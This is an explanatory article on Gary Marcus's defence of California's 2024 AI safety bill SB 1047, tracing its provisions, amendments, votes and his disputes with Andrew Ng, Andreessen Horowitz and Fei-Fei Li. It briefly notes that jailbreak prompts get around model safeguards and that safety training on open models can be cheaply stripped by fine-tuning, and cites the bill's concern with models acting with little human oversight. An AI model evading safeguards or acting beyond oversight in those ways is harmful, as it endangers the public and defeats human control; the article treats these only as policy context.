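# Gary Marcus's advocacy for California's AI safety bill SB 1047, and his disputes with its opponents

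## What SB 1047 required, and why Marcus took part in the debate

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest and most expensive AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it on 7 February. Both houses of the legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had long argued that the AI industry oversold its products, was one of the bill's most persistent public defenders. He argued for it in his newsletter, on X and in the press, and quarrelled by name with several of its best-known opponents. Much of the quarrel was about what the bill contained. The legislature printed twelve versions in seven months, so a claim about the bill that was fair in early June could be wrong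 by September.

### Marcus before SB 1047

Marcus is professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. He founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016. He is best known as a critic of large language models, which learn to predict text by training on enormous amounts of it and are used in chatbots such as ChatGPT. He thinks these models make things up because they have no reliable grasp of facts, and that more data and computing power will not fix the problem.

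That opinion did not stop Marcus from supporting a bill about mass casualties. In a March 2023 newsletter essay called *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he had argued that a system need not be very intelligent to do serious damage if it is unreliable, widely available and open to abuse. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.) The same month he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

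On 16 May 2023, Marcus testified before a US Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Marcus asked for a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs, and for a monitoring agency that could recall products already in use. Altman suggested that government license the most capable models. Congress had enacted neither man's proposals when Wiener introduced his bill. Marcus expanded on his demands in his book *Taming Silicon Valley*, published in September 2024, when SB 1047 was already on Newsom's desk. They included transparency, legal liability for harm, independent oversight and a dedicated AI agency.

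SB 1047 was modest compared with that list. It did not require official approval before a model's release, and it largely did not cover misinformation, one of the harms that worried Marcus most. But it provided for independent audits, published safety plans and legal action in the state where most of the leading American laboratories are based. It also had a real chance of becoming law, which no comparable federal bill had. Wiener said he would probably not have proposed it if Congress had acted, according to LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill*.

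### Which models and which harms

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", defined as those whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and required computing power costing more than $100 million at average cloud prices. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), put the computing threshold at roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model. The duties would therefore have applied to future models and the few companies able to pay for them. From 2027 a state agency could have raised or lowered the computing threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million floor, apart from a yearly adjustment for inflation.

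Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model to change or specialise its behaviour, made it harder to decide who was responsible for a model. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model, with the duties that entailed. Otherwise, the original developer kept some responsibility for what other people made from its model. In their analysis of the June text, the Assembly committee's staff cited leaked specifications suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). According to OpenAI, fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the staff estimated at about 200,000 tokens. They doubted that a developer could guarantee that a model would remain safe after fine-tuning on any amount of data between those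 two figures. The problem was greatest for open-source models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter.

The final wording eased this, perhaps by accident. Read literally, it excluded a copy that someone had fine-tuned for less than $10 million from both "covered models" and "covered model derivatives", the bill's term for the copies and variants that a developer also had to consider. But the developer's tests still had to address the risks of later modification, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning.

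All these duties concerned "critical harm", which meant one of the following:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight, in ways that would be a serious enough crime if a person did them;
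- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The last item was somewhat open to interpretation, but the exclusions narrowed the definition further. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or from a covered model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed. Defamation and racist hiring recommendations produced by a model were matters for other laws.

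### What a developer had to do

Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, and had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting training and every copy and derivative under the developer's own control. This duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol setting out its safeguards, its testing procedure and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. A senior employee had to be responsible for compliance, and the company had to publish the protocol, redacting it only to protect public safety, trade secrets and other legally confidential information.

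Before using or releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could reasonably cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records that would let third parties repeat the tests. The developer then had to take reasonable care to put suitable safeguards in place, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The company made this decision itself, subject to later challenge in court. This was the main difference from the drug-style review that Marcus had requested in Washington, in which a regulator would have decided first.

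The developer's duties continued after release. From 2026 it had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. It also had to send the attorney general a yearly statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, and report any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it. The bill protected employees and contractors who took concerns to the attorney general or the state labour commissioner. This protection also covered warnings about models too small for the rest of the bill, provided the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

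Two other provisions attracted less attention. The bill required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. It also provided for planning CalCompute, a public cluster for researchers and startups, if the legislature later funded it.

### What the attorney general could do

The state attorney general was responsible for enforcement and could bring a civil action. A court could impose a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the bill's $100 million threshold, the maximum first penalty was $10 million. The court could also award damages, including punitive damages. The attorney general could also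 seek an injunction, and the text did not require harm to have occurred first.

The central legal test was "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law. To judge whether a developer had met it, a court would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. As the Senate Judiciary Committee noted in the spring in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), California already held people responsible for injuries they caused by failing to take ordinary care. SB 1047 left that law in place and added the written plan, the audit and the state's power to act on them.

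### How the text changed

Most of the disputed features were different earlier in the year. The table shows the bill at four points. The Senate passed the version of 16 May, and Wiener amended it again on 5 June as it entered its first Assembly committee. The legislature made its last amendments on 22 August, so the August text is the final one.

| Text | Coverage | Standard of care | Perjury | Shutdown | Enforcement |
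|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March (introduced 7 February) | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance; no cost floor | Developer must "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, or adopt safeguards | Applies to the developer's safety determination | Full shutdown, which Senate staff also called a "kill switch" | Injunctions, damages and deletion of the model after harm or imminent risk; penalties of up to 10%, then 30%, of development cost excluding labour |
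| 5 June | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | Reasonable assurance that the model has no hazardous capability, or safeguards | Applies to certificates of exemption and compliance | Copies held by the developer or a cluster operator; openly licensed copies excluded | Same remedies |
| 20 June | Same, plus models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | Reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk of critical harm; no exemption | Applies to certificates of compliance | Recast to exclude derivatives outside the developer's control | Same remedies; compulsory audits from 2028 |
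| 22 August (enrolled 3 September) | Same, but fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million | Reasonable care | None; a signed statement instead | Only models and derivatives the developer controls | Penalties based on computing cost and tied to harm or imminent threat; injunctions; audits from 2026 |

The early drafts exempted developers from most duties if they could rule out a "hazardous capability", meaning a model's ability to enable one of the disasters on the list. By early June this was called the "limited duty exemption". To qualify, a developer needed "reasonable assurance" that the model had no such capability, which the text defined as something short of full or practical certainty. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that a company had to decide whether a model qualified before training it, but could not test a model that did not exist. The Assembly committee's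 staff also found the arrangement confusing and removed the exemption, so that every developer of a covered model had to plan and test. Wiener accepted the change at the hearing on 18 June, according to the CalMatters transcript.

The shutdown rule had also alarmed open-source developers, who feared having to build a switch into models they would no longer control after release. The 5 June text already excluded openly licensed copies, but the Chamber of Commerce called the wording unnecessarily difficult to interpret. The committee replaced it with a simpler definition and assured the open-source community that downloaded models would contain no "immutable kill switch". The new definition still listed "a covered model" without specifying that the developer had to control it, a condition that the final text added.

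In August the legislature changed the bill's standard from reasonable assurance to reasonable care, dropped the perjury clause, and removed the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have overseen developers. The bill kept a nine-member board within an existing agency. Marcus thought the amended bill was weaker but still supported it.

### The votes, and who stood where

The Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day. These official tallies appear in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Counts published at the time vary. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, gave the last vote as 29–9. Newsom vetoed the bill a month later,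 objecting mainly that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by the risks of their use.

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Its supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern neural networks, as well as Elon Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations opposed it, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and several equally eminent researchers, among them Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun. Nancy Pelosi and other Democratic members of Congress from California also opposed it. The AI companies took different positions. OpenAI told Wiener in August that rules for frontier models should be made at the federal level, the Los Angeles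 Times reported in *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill addressed "real and serious concerns with catastrophic risk", but he did not endorse it.

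## June 2024: Marcus answers Andrew Ng on who should pay for harm

In early June 2024, about two weeks after the Senate passed SB 1047, Andrew Ng and Lauren Wagner each published an attack on it. Ng, who founded the research group Google Brain and now runs an AI education company and an investment fund, wrote a letter to his newsletter's readers, *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024). Wagner, founder of Radium Ventures, wrote an opinion piece for the technology news site The Information. Marcus answered both in a newsletter post, *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047* (2024).

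### Ng's argument

Ng thought the bill had many faults but wrote about only one, its rule on "hazardous capability". Early drafts used that term for a model's ability to enable a disaster. He feared that a developer could be liable if somebody else used its model to cause, say, $500 million in damage. No developer can guarantee this won't happen, so he expected the rule to stifle AI companies and especially open-source developers.

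Ng's argument depends on a distinction between technologies and applications. A technology is a tool with many uses, and an application is a product built for a particular need. An electric motor is a technology that can go into applications such as a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for the bombs, Ng argued, they would close down or sell only motors too small to be useful, and the public would lose dialysis machines too. A regulator can examine a blender and decide whether it is safe, but cannot decide this from the motor alone. Ng credited the point to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had compared building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they also wrote that policymakers had no meaningful basis for choosing a computing threshold.

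The technical evidence supported Ng. Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. Anyone who downloads an open-source model can remove this training by fine-tuning, and Ng knew of no defence against this. Closed models are vulnerable too, because users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get around the safeguards. Ng cited work by Cem Anil of Anthropic and colleagues on one jailbreak that is hard to stop. A careful developer acting in good faith could therefore release a model that a criminal then uses to do enormous damage.

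But the bill did not require a guarantee. The 5 June text, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced in its analysis, required the developer of a non-exempt model to have "reasonable safeguards" against catastrophic misuse and to withhold the model if an unreasonable risk remained. "Reasonable assurance" explicitly meant less than certainty. The text also counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without such a model. An ordinary motor would be unlikely to meet that test, since a bomb-maker can easily buy one.

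Ng had better grounds for worrying about what other people might do to a model. Under the bill, a capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out, and the developer's safeguards had to cover modified versions too. If nobody knows how to make safeguards survive fine-tuning, the developer of a dangerous open-source model might have no lawful way to release it.

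### How modest was the bill?

Marcus began by listing what the bill would not do. It would not give private citizens a new right to sue, and would not ban research or the training and release of large models. Its strictest rules would not apply to training runs costing less than $100 million. It would not create a system like the Food and Drug Administration's for drugs, in which the state would have to approve models before release. Marcus considered the bill much weaker than what he and Altman had discussed in the Senate the year before.

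The list was accurate for the 5 June text, though the point about release needs qualifying. That text directed developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The Assembly committee's staff thought this might only oblige developers to try not to release it, and later that month the committee replaced the word with a clear prohibition. The amended bill could keep a particular model off the market, but it still didn't ban any general class of models.

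Marcus also said that every company subject to the strictest rules was worth billions and could do some paperwork and run a few tests as easily as he could pay for a driver's licence. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the open-source platform Hugging Face, objected that public bodies, philanthropic organisations and coalitions of researchers might also train models covered by the bill (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). That is fair, but any group with $100 million to spend on computing could probably afford testing too.

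None of this answers Ng. A bill can be modest in most respects and still contain one duty that developers cannot fulfil.

### Who pays when something goes wrong

In his main reply, Marcus accused Ng of being happy for society to "pick up the tab" for disasters costing half a billion dollars. He compared AI developers to the factories that once released toxic chemicals and left others to deal with them. He joked that he would ask his insurance company to cover the first half billion dollars of anything stupid he did.

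Economists call such costs negative externalities because they fall on people who neither make nor buy the product. Liability gives a company more reason to prevent the damage, and leaves the company, which knows its product best, to find the cheapest way to make it safer. Marcus used the argument again that September in *Taming Silicon Valley*. *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes a passage from the book in which he complained that AI companies wanted citizens to absorb the costs of misinformation and of kidnapping schemes that use cloned voices, two problems SB 1047 would have done little about.

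The comparison with factories is imperfect because a factory releases its own pollution, whereas Ng was concerned about harm that a third person chooses to cause. Ng's motor example also suggests a problem that Marcus did not discuss. Developers do not receive all the benefits of their models, especially when they give them away, so a law that makes them pay for all the misuse could leave the public with too few useful models. This weakens the case for making developers pay for every harm, but not the case for making them pay when they have been careless.

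SB 1047 was closer to the second idea. A disaster alone would not have made a developer liable under the bill, because the attorney general had to show that the developer had violated its duties. The June text let the attorney general seek damages for victims, but it capped the first penalty for a $100 million model at about $10 million, a fiftieth of the damage in Marcus's example. Existing negligence law still applied, though victims might struggle to prove that a developer was responsible for another person's crime.

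Marcus's argument therefore supports a stricter law than the one he was defending. He seems to have been comfortable with that, since he ended by saying the legislature should strengthen the bill.

### Do explosives answer the motor analogy?

Marcus quoted Ng's short summary of his argument on X, which left out the motor example. One reader commented under Marcus's post that he had "cherry picked and twisted" Ng's words. The reader pasted in the passage about motors and bombs and asked for a reply. Another reader agreed with Ng about the hazardous-capability clause and asked whether a pencil factory should be liable when the film assassin John Wick kills three men with a pencil.

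The post did contain the material for an answer. Marcus wrote that explosives are a "dual-use technology", with both peaceful and destructive uses. The law still regulates how companies make and distribute them, who may buy them, and what the companies must report.

This is a counterexample to Ng's general principle, "regulate applications, not technology." An explosive is a technology by his definition, since a quarry and a terrorist can use the same material, yet governments regulate the material without waiting to see what somebody builds with it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, reached the similar conclusion that some AI safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the product or the setting where people use it, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful.

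Marcus did not argue that a large AI model resembles an explosive more than a motor. Explosives are inherently dangerous, while most uses of a language model are harmless, and in June 2024 nobody had trained a model large enough to fall under the bill. The limited duty exemption in the 5 June text was a fairly sensible way, at least in principle, to handle uncertainty about how dangerous such models would be. It freed models without hazardous capabilities from most duties, treating them much like motors, and applied the stricter rules to the rest. The Assembly committee removed the exemption later that month.

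The rules Marcus mentioned are about taking care, checking buyers and reporting. They are a good precedent for the bill's safety testing and incident reports, but a weaker one for making a manufacturer answer for a customer's crime. An explosives company can refuse a suspicious buyer, but the developer of an open-source model cannot control who uses it once the files are public.

### The "free pass" and open-source developers

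Marcus went further and wrote that people like Ng seemed to want "an absolute free pass for AI", however much damage it might cause. He added that Ng was apparently against any compulsory safety testing. Ng's letter does not support this. Ng mentioned safety assessments when he described the bill, but the objection he developed was about liability for misuse. He also called some medical uses of AI risky, and said that regulators could make particular applications safe or ban whole classes of them.

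In July, Ng told Goldman that some proposals for regulating AI were sensible and that he wanted rules against non-consensual deepfake pornography. In *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), a TIME essay published in late August, he welcomed a Senate bill on such deepfakes and the Federal Trade Commission's action against fake product reviews. He conceded that amendments had made SB 1047 "less bad", but still considered it harmful.

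Marcus's charge is stronger if it is limited to the harms that SB 1047 addressed. If an attacker downloads a model and uses it to plan an attack on a power grid, there may be no separate AI application for a regulator to inspect. The attack is already a crime, but Ng's approach would leave the model's developer with no specific safety duty. Ng proposed government-funded research into harms that might still be unidentified, followed by rules for harmful applications. Waiting for better evidence would have given little protection if the first clear evidence had been a catastrophe.

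Marcus bluntly asked why the law should exempt open-source developers if they could not certify that their models would not cause massive harm. His position follows from his argument about cost, because the victims of an attack are no better off if the attacker got the model for free. Ng's strongest technical point also supports Marcus's position. If no known safeguard survives fine-tuning, that is a reason for caution about publishing a model that could enable mass casualties, particularly since nobody can recall it afterwards.

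Marcus did not discuss the drawbacks of that caution. Ng argued in TIME that open models let academic researchers study advanced systems and find their flaws, and that they increase competition. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, doubted that open-source developers could track later changes to their models at all, and said in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* (2024) that compliance would remain a significant burden even after the amendments. Wiener believed the amendments had met the main concerns, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). He pointed to the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning and the limits on duties for models outside a developer's control. These changes came after Marcus's post, which had called for no concessions to open source.

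### Did the critics name any provisions?

Marcus complained that neither critic had said which requirements would stifle anyone, whether the annual reports, the off switch or the safety tests. He had a point about Wagner, who used general language such as "sweeping and restrictive". But Marcus had just quoted Ng's objection to the hazardous capability provision, and Ng had explained why he thought developers could not comply with it.

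In a passage that Marcus quoted, Wagner wrote that anyone training a covered model had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that nobody would use it to enable a hazardous capability. Marcus replied that developers could either state that they did not expect anything bad to happen or do their best to reduce the harm. His account was closer to the bill's text. The first certificate was for developers claiming the exemption, and it had to explain the basis for their judgement, not promise how everyone would behave in future. A developer who made an honest mistake about the exemption before training was also protected if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped using the model until it complied with the other rules. But Marcus's paraphrase made the exemption sound easier to get than it was, since the developer also had to allow a margin for safety and consider later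 modifications.

Marcus was right to question another of Wagner's claims. She had quoted an industry group's warning that new models would face regulatory challenges that dominant companies did not, and he could find no provision that did this. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, later told the Assembly committee that the bill gave special treatment to the largest existing models and to "derivative" models built on them. The June text did exempt most derivatives, which could have encouraged developers to build on an established company's model instead of training their own. But an established company training a new covered model had the same duties as a newcomer. The text also gave newcomers some help by letting a model qualify for the exemption if it was less capable than another model that already had one.

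The weakness in Marcus's complaint became obvious within two weeks. The California Chamber of Commerce sent the Assembly committee detailed objections to the exemption and the shutdown rule. The committee removed the exemption and rewrote the definition of a shutdown.

### Promises in Washington and opposition in Sacramento

Finally, Marcus accused AI companies of hypocrisy. OpenAI's Sam Altman had told the Senate that AI needed regulation, and Microsoft and Alphabet had said they supported it. Now that a bill had a chance of passing, lobbyists were meeting state senators, and as far as Marcus knew, none of these companies supported the bill or had proposed a substantial alternative. He compared them to Mark Zuckerberg, who he thought had been insincere in telling the Senate that he wanted social media regulation. He also argued that the bill would only hold the companies to their existing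 promises to test their models.

The promise dated from July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI told the White House that they would test their systems for safety before release, share information about risks and invest in cybersecurity (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). The commitments were not legally binding and applied only to generative models more powerful than the best then available, according to JD Supra (2023). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks, define the risks they would consider intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those limits.

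The Seoul promise was close to what SB 1047 required, and Marcus was right that companies which meant it should already have budgeted for the testing. The Assembly committee's staff also noted that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers claimed to follow. But the companies had not agreed to let California's attorney general sue them over those procedures, or to sign certificates under penalty of perjury. A company can sincerely intend to keep a promise and still object to the penalties for breaking it, but that is a reason to negotiate over enforcement rather than to have none. Marcus did not trust the industry to regulate itself, and he cited Microsoft's new Recall feature, which regularly took screenshots of a user's computer and, according to him, indexed them in a plain-text database.

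Marcus's evidence for the hypocrisy charge was thin at the time. Ng ran none of the seven companies, and an investor's opinion piece was little evidence of what Microsoft or Google wanted. A reader offered more useful evidence under the post, listing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon among the companies that belonged to trade groups opposing the bill. Still, membership is only indirect evidence of a company's position. Amodei said on a podcast in June that the regulation was premature and that the industry should first reach a consensus on "responsible scaling" policies, in which companies tie their safeguards to their models' abilities. By late August he had told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

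In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) said it supported regulation but wanted Congress to write the rules for frontier models. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with nuclear, chemical and biological risks, and that states would compete with them for scarce specialists. He also argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and weaken the United States against China. He thought states should deal with issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

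Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue, but doubted that it would. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), his office added that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill. That was nearly true, since Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing the safety protocols, but not to what the protocols had to contain.

A preference for federal law is not hypocritical in itself. Lemley also thought regulation should be national or global, partly to avoid inconsistent laws, though he doubted Congress would act. The federal bills that OpenAI supported are a better test. Kwon named three. By his description, one would give congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, another would widen access to research resources, and the third would pay for AI education. He did not say that any of them would require OpenAI to test a model or prevent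 its release. Fifteen months earlier, Altman had suggested to the Senate that the government should license the most capable models. Marcus's charge was therefore stronger in August than when he made it, at least against OpenAI.

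## August 2024: the dispute with Andreessen Horowitz and Fei-Fei Li over what the bill said

By August 2024, much of the argument about SB 1047 concerned its wording. On 2 August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) sent Senator Wiener a fourteen-page letter opposing the bill. Four days later Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist often called the "godmother of AI", attacked the bill in Fortune, and Marcus answered her in an open letter. When a16z and Li wrote, the current version of the bill was dated 3 July. It still contained the perjury clause and the "reasonable assurance" standard, which the legislature removed later in August.

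### Wiener, a16z and Li

Wiener had begun the exchange with a16z on 1 July, when he accused the firm and the startup accelerator Y Combinator of frightening founders with false claims in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). He wrote that the bill would not send developers to prison for failing to foresee harm, ban open-source releases, or cover startups. He also argued that it would not drive companies out of the state, since it applied to anyone doing business in California.

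Andreessen Horowitz (2024) disputed nearly all of this. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, argued that the bill's thresholds would cover startups, that company officers would risk criminal liability, and that terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "reasonable assurance" were too vague to follow. He thought the shutdown rule applied even to models that a developer no longer controlled, and that the bill favoured closed models over open ones. He also considered the bill unconstitutional, and thought it unnecessary because federal law already banned bioweapons and large cyberattacks. That last argument is weak, since those laws punish attackers, not careless developers.

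In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...*, Li (2024) argued that the bill would punish developers for uses they could not predict, devastate open-source development with its "kill switch", and cripple research in universities and the public sector. She also objected that it did nothing about bias or deepfakes.

Li's essay was influential. Fortune (2024) reported that eight members of Congress sided with her when they urged Newsom to veto the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi when she came out against it. Nine days after Li's essay, Bengio (2024) defended the bill in Fortune as "a positive and reasonable step".

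### Did developers have to predict every use?

Li wrote that if somebody misused a model, the bill would hold both that person and the original developer liable, although no developer could foresee every use. Marcus replied that the bill did not require developers to foresee every use. It covered a few kinds of disaster, and even for those it required only "reasonable safeguards". He added that companies had already promised much of this work in voluntary commitments.

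Marcus was right on the main point. The July text still required reasonable assurance, not certainty. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) listed the belief that the bill required certainty among the four most significant errors in the debate. Opponents at Caltech had made a similar mistake when they called the supposed standard of proof "virtually impossible" to meet.

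But Marcus understated what the bill required. Developers had to adopt safeguards and withhold any model that still posed an unreasonable risk. They had to think hard about disastrous uses, including some that might become possible only after someone else altered the model, though they did not have to foresee every use.

### Would the shutdown rule have ended open-source AI?

Li feared that programmers would stop building on open models if somebody could delete the programs they had downloaded. Marcus answered that, "as I understand the latest version", the shutdown rule did not apply to open-source models outside the original developer's control. Wiener had been more definite in July, when he told a16z that a recent amendment had made this "crystal clear".

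The amendment had not limited the shutdown requirement to models that a developer controlled. The text that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published in June defined a full shutdown as stopping any of three things: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", or all covered model derivatives "controlled by a developer". The condition about control appeared only in the third item. In its August letter, a16z pointed this out and concluded that a developer had to be able to shut down every covered model, wherever it was running.

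The definition could also be read as not requiring the original developer to be able to switch off a copy that somebody else had downloaded. The bill counted an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, so a downloaded copy would fall under the third item. This is probably the better reading, because if "a covered model" already included every copy, there would have been little point in limiting the rule on unmodified copies to those the developer controlled. The committee's staff also explained that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model, rather than into the model itself.

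Still, a developer deciding whether to publish a model worth $100 million might not want to rely on the better reading of the bill. Brookings called this claim of Li's "more ambiguous" than the other alleged misrepresentations, and the legislature removed the doubt only in its last amendments. Marcus's cautious phrasing was therefore sensible, but he was too quick to suggest that Li had simply got the bill wrong.

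In its letter, a16z claimed more than the ambiguity justified. It argued that every model would need a kill switch because nobody could know before training whether a model would be covered. But the thresholds depended on computing power and its cost, which developers have to budget for in advance.

Open-source developers had more reason to worry about the ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks. According to Brookings, determined people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might decide that publishing a model with dangerous capabilities was careless when its safeguards were so easy to remove. Neither Li nor Marcus discussed this, although it was close to the problem Andrew Ng had raised in June with his comparison to electric motors.

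### Startups and universities

Li also wrote that the bill would hurt "little tech". Marcus replied, much as he had in June, that companies able to spend $100 million on training a model were "not exactly 'little-tech'".

In its reply to Wiener, a16z made a more detailed argument about startups. It said that even early-stage companies routinely had training costs above $100 million, and that several companies it had invested in had raised more than that for training. But the bill counted only the cost of the computing power used to train a single model, so a company could raise and spend far more than $100 million without being covered. The bill's threshold of 10^26 computing operations was also twice the largest known training run, for Google's Gemini Ultra, which the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) put at 5 × 10^25.

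The letter also stated that at least three existing models exceeded the bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. That threshold applied to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. The three were new models, which had a higher threshold, and none came from a small company.

a16z also wrongly claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The duties fell only on a "developer", meaning someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one with enough computing power. Brookings pointed out this error too, but it was unfair to a16z on a related point. The firm had written that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs", and the July text did set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. Foley & Lardner estimated that 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, so reaching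 the fine-tuning threshold would have cost about $30 million. That was too much for most startups in 2024, but the price of computing was falling and a state agency could have lowered the threshold from 2027. The legislature resolved a16z's objection in August by adding a $10 million minimum.

Li's argument about universities seemed weaker. She conceded that academic models were below the threshold but argued that they might cross it if public investment grew. A university able to pay for such a model could presumably afford to test it too. Public universities might have been exempt anyway, because the bill's definition of a "person" ended with "any other nongovernmental organization".

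Li's better argument was that the bill could hurt researchers who rely on models released by others. Computer science students learn by studying open models, and most universities cannot train large ones themselves. If the bill discouraged a company such as Meta from publishing its models, universities would suffer even though the bill placed no duties on them. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, similarly predicted in The Nation (2024) that Meta would be fine but that "AI start-ups will just die". Marcus's point about the $100 million threshold does not address this problem. The harm would have depended on how many large models companies withheld, and nobody had good evidence about that.

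### Three models under the final text

To see how the thresholds worked, suppose company A spends $150 million on computing to train a new model and publishes it. Company B spends $12 million fine-tuning a copy, and company C spends $2 million fine-tuning another. The table applies the California Legislature's final text, using Foley & Lardner's estimate that 10^26 operations cost $100 million.

| Model | Computing power | Status | Who had duties |
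|---|---|---|---|
| A: new model, $150 million | 1.5 × 10^26 operations | Covered model | A, in full |
| B: fine-tuned copy, $12 million | 1.2 × 10^25 operations | Covered model derivative | A; none for B |
| C: fine-tuned copy, $2 million | 2 × 10^24 operations | Neither, if read literally | None for C; A still had to test for the risks of later modification |

Company A met both tests for a new model, so it had all the duties of a developer. The maximum penalty for a harmful or imminently dangerous violation was $15 million the first time and $45 million after that, plus any damages.

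Company B spent more than the $10 million minimum, but its fine-tuning used less than half the computing power needed to create a new covered model. It therefore had no duties as a developer, and company A had to take reasonable care that B's version did not pose an unreasonable risk. If the price of computing fell by 60 percent, B's $12 million would buy the required 3 × 10^25 operations, and B would have to write its own protocol and meet the other requirements.

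Company C was far below both thresholds. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states that someone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no obligations under the bill. A could not have used its terms of service to pass its liability on to B or C, because the bill made such clauses void. B and C would still have been subject to ordinary negligence law.

The July text would also have left B and C without duties, because neither did enough fine-tuning to become a developer. The main difference was that C's model would clearly have been a derivative that A was responsible for.

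### Could an honest mistake have led to prison?

One of the best-known criticisms of the bill came from Y Combinator, which had claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Li did not repeat this claim, and Marcus did not discuss it in his letter to her.

The claim was wrong. The July text required a senior officer to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying. Perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement, so a bad prediction or an honest error would not have qualified, as Wiener told both firms. Brookings agreed, and noted that prosecutors rarely charge anyone with perjury because intent is hard to prove. It also reported a more reasonable worry, that an ambitious prosecutor might use the clause against a company.

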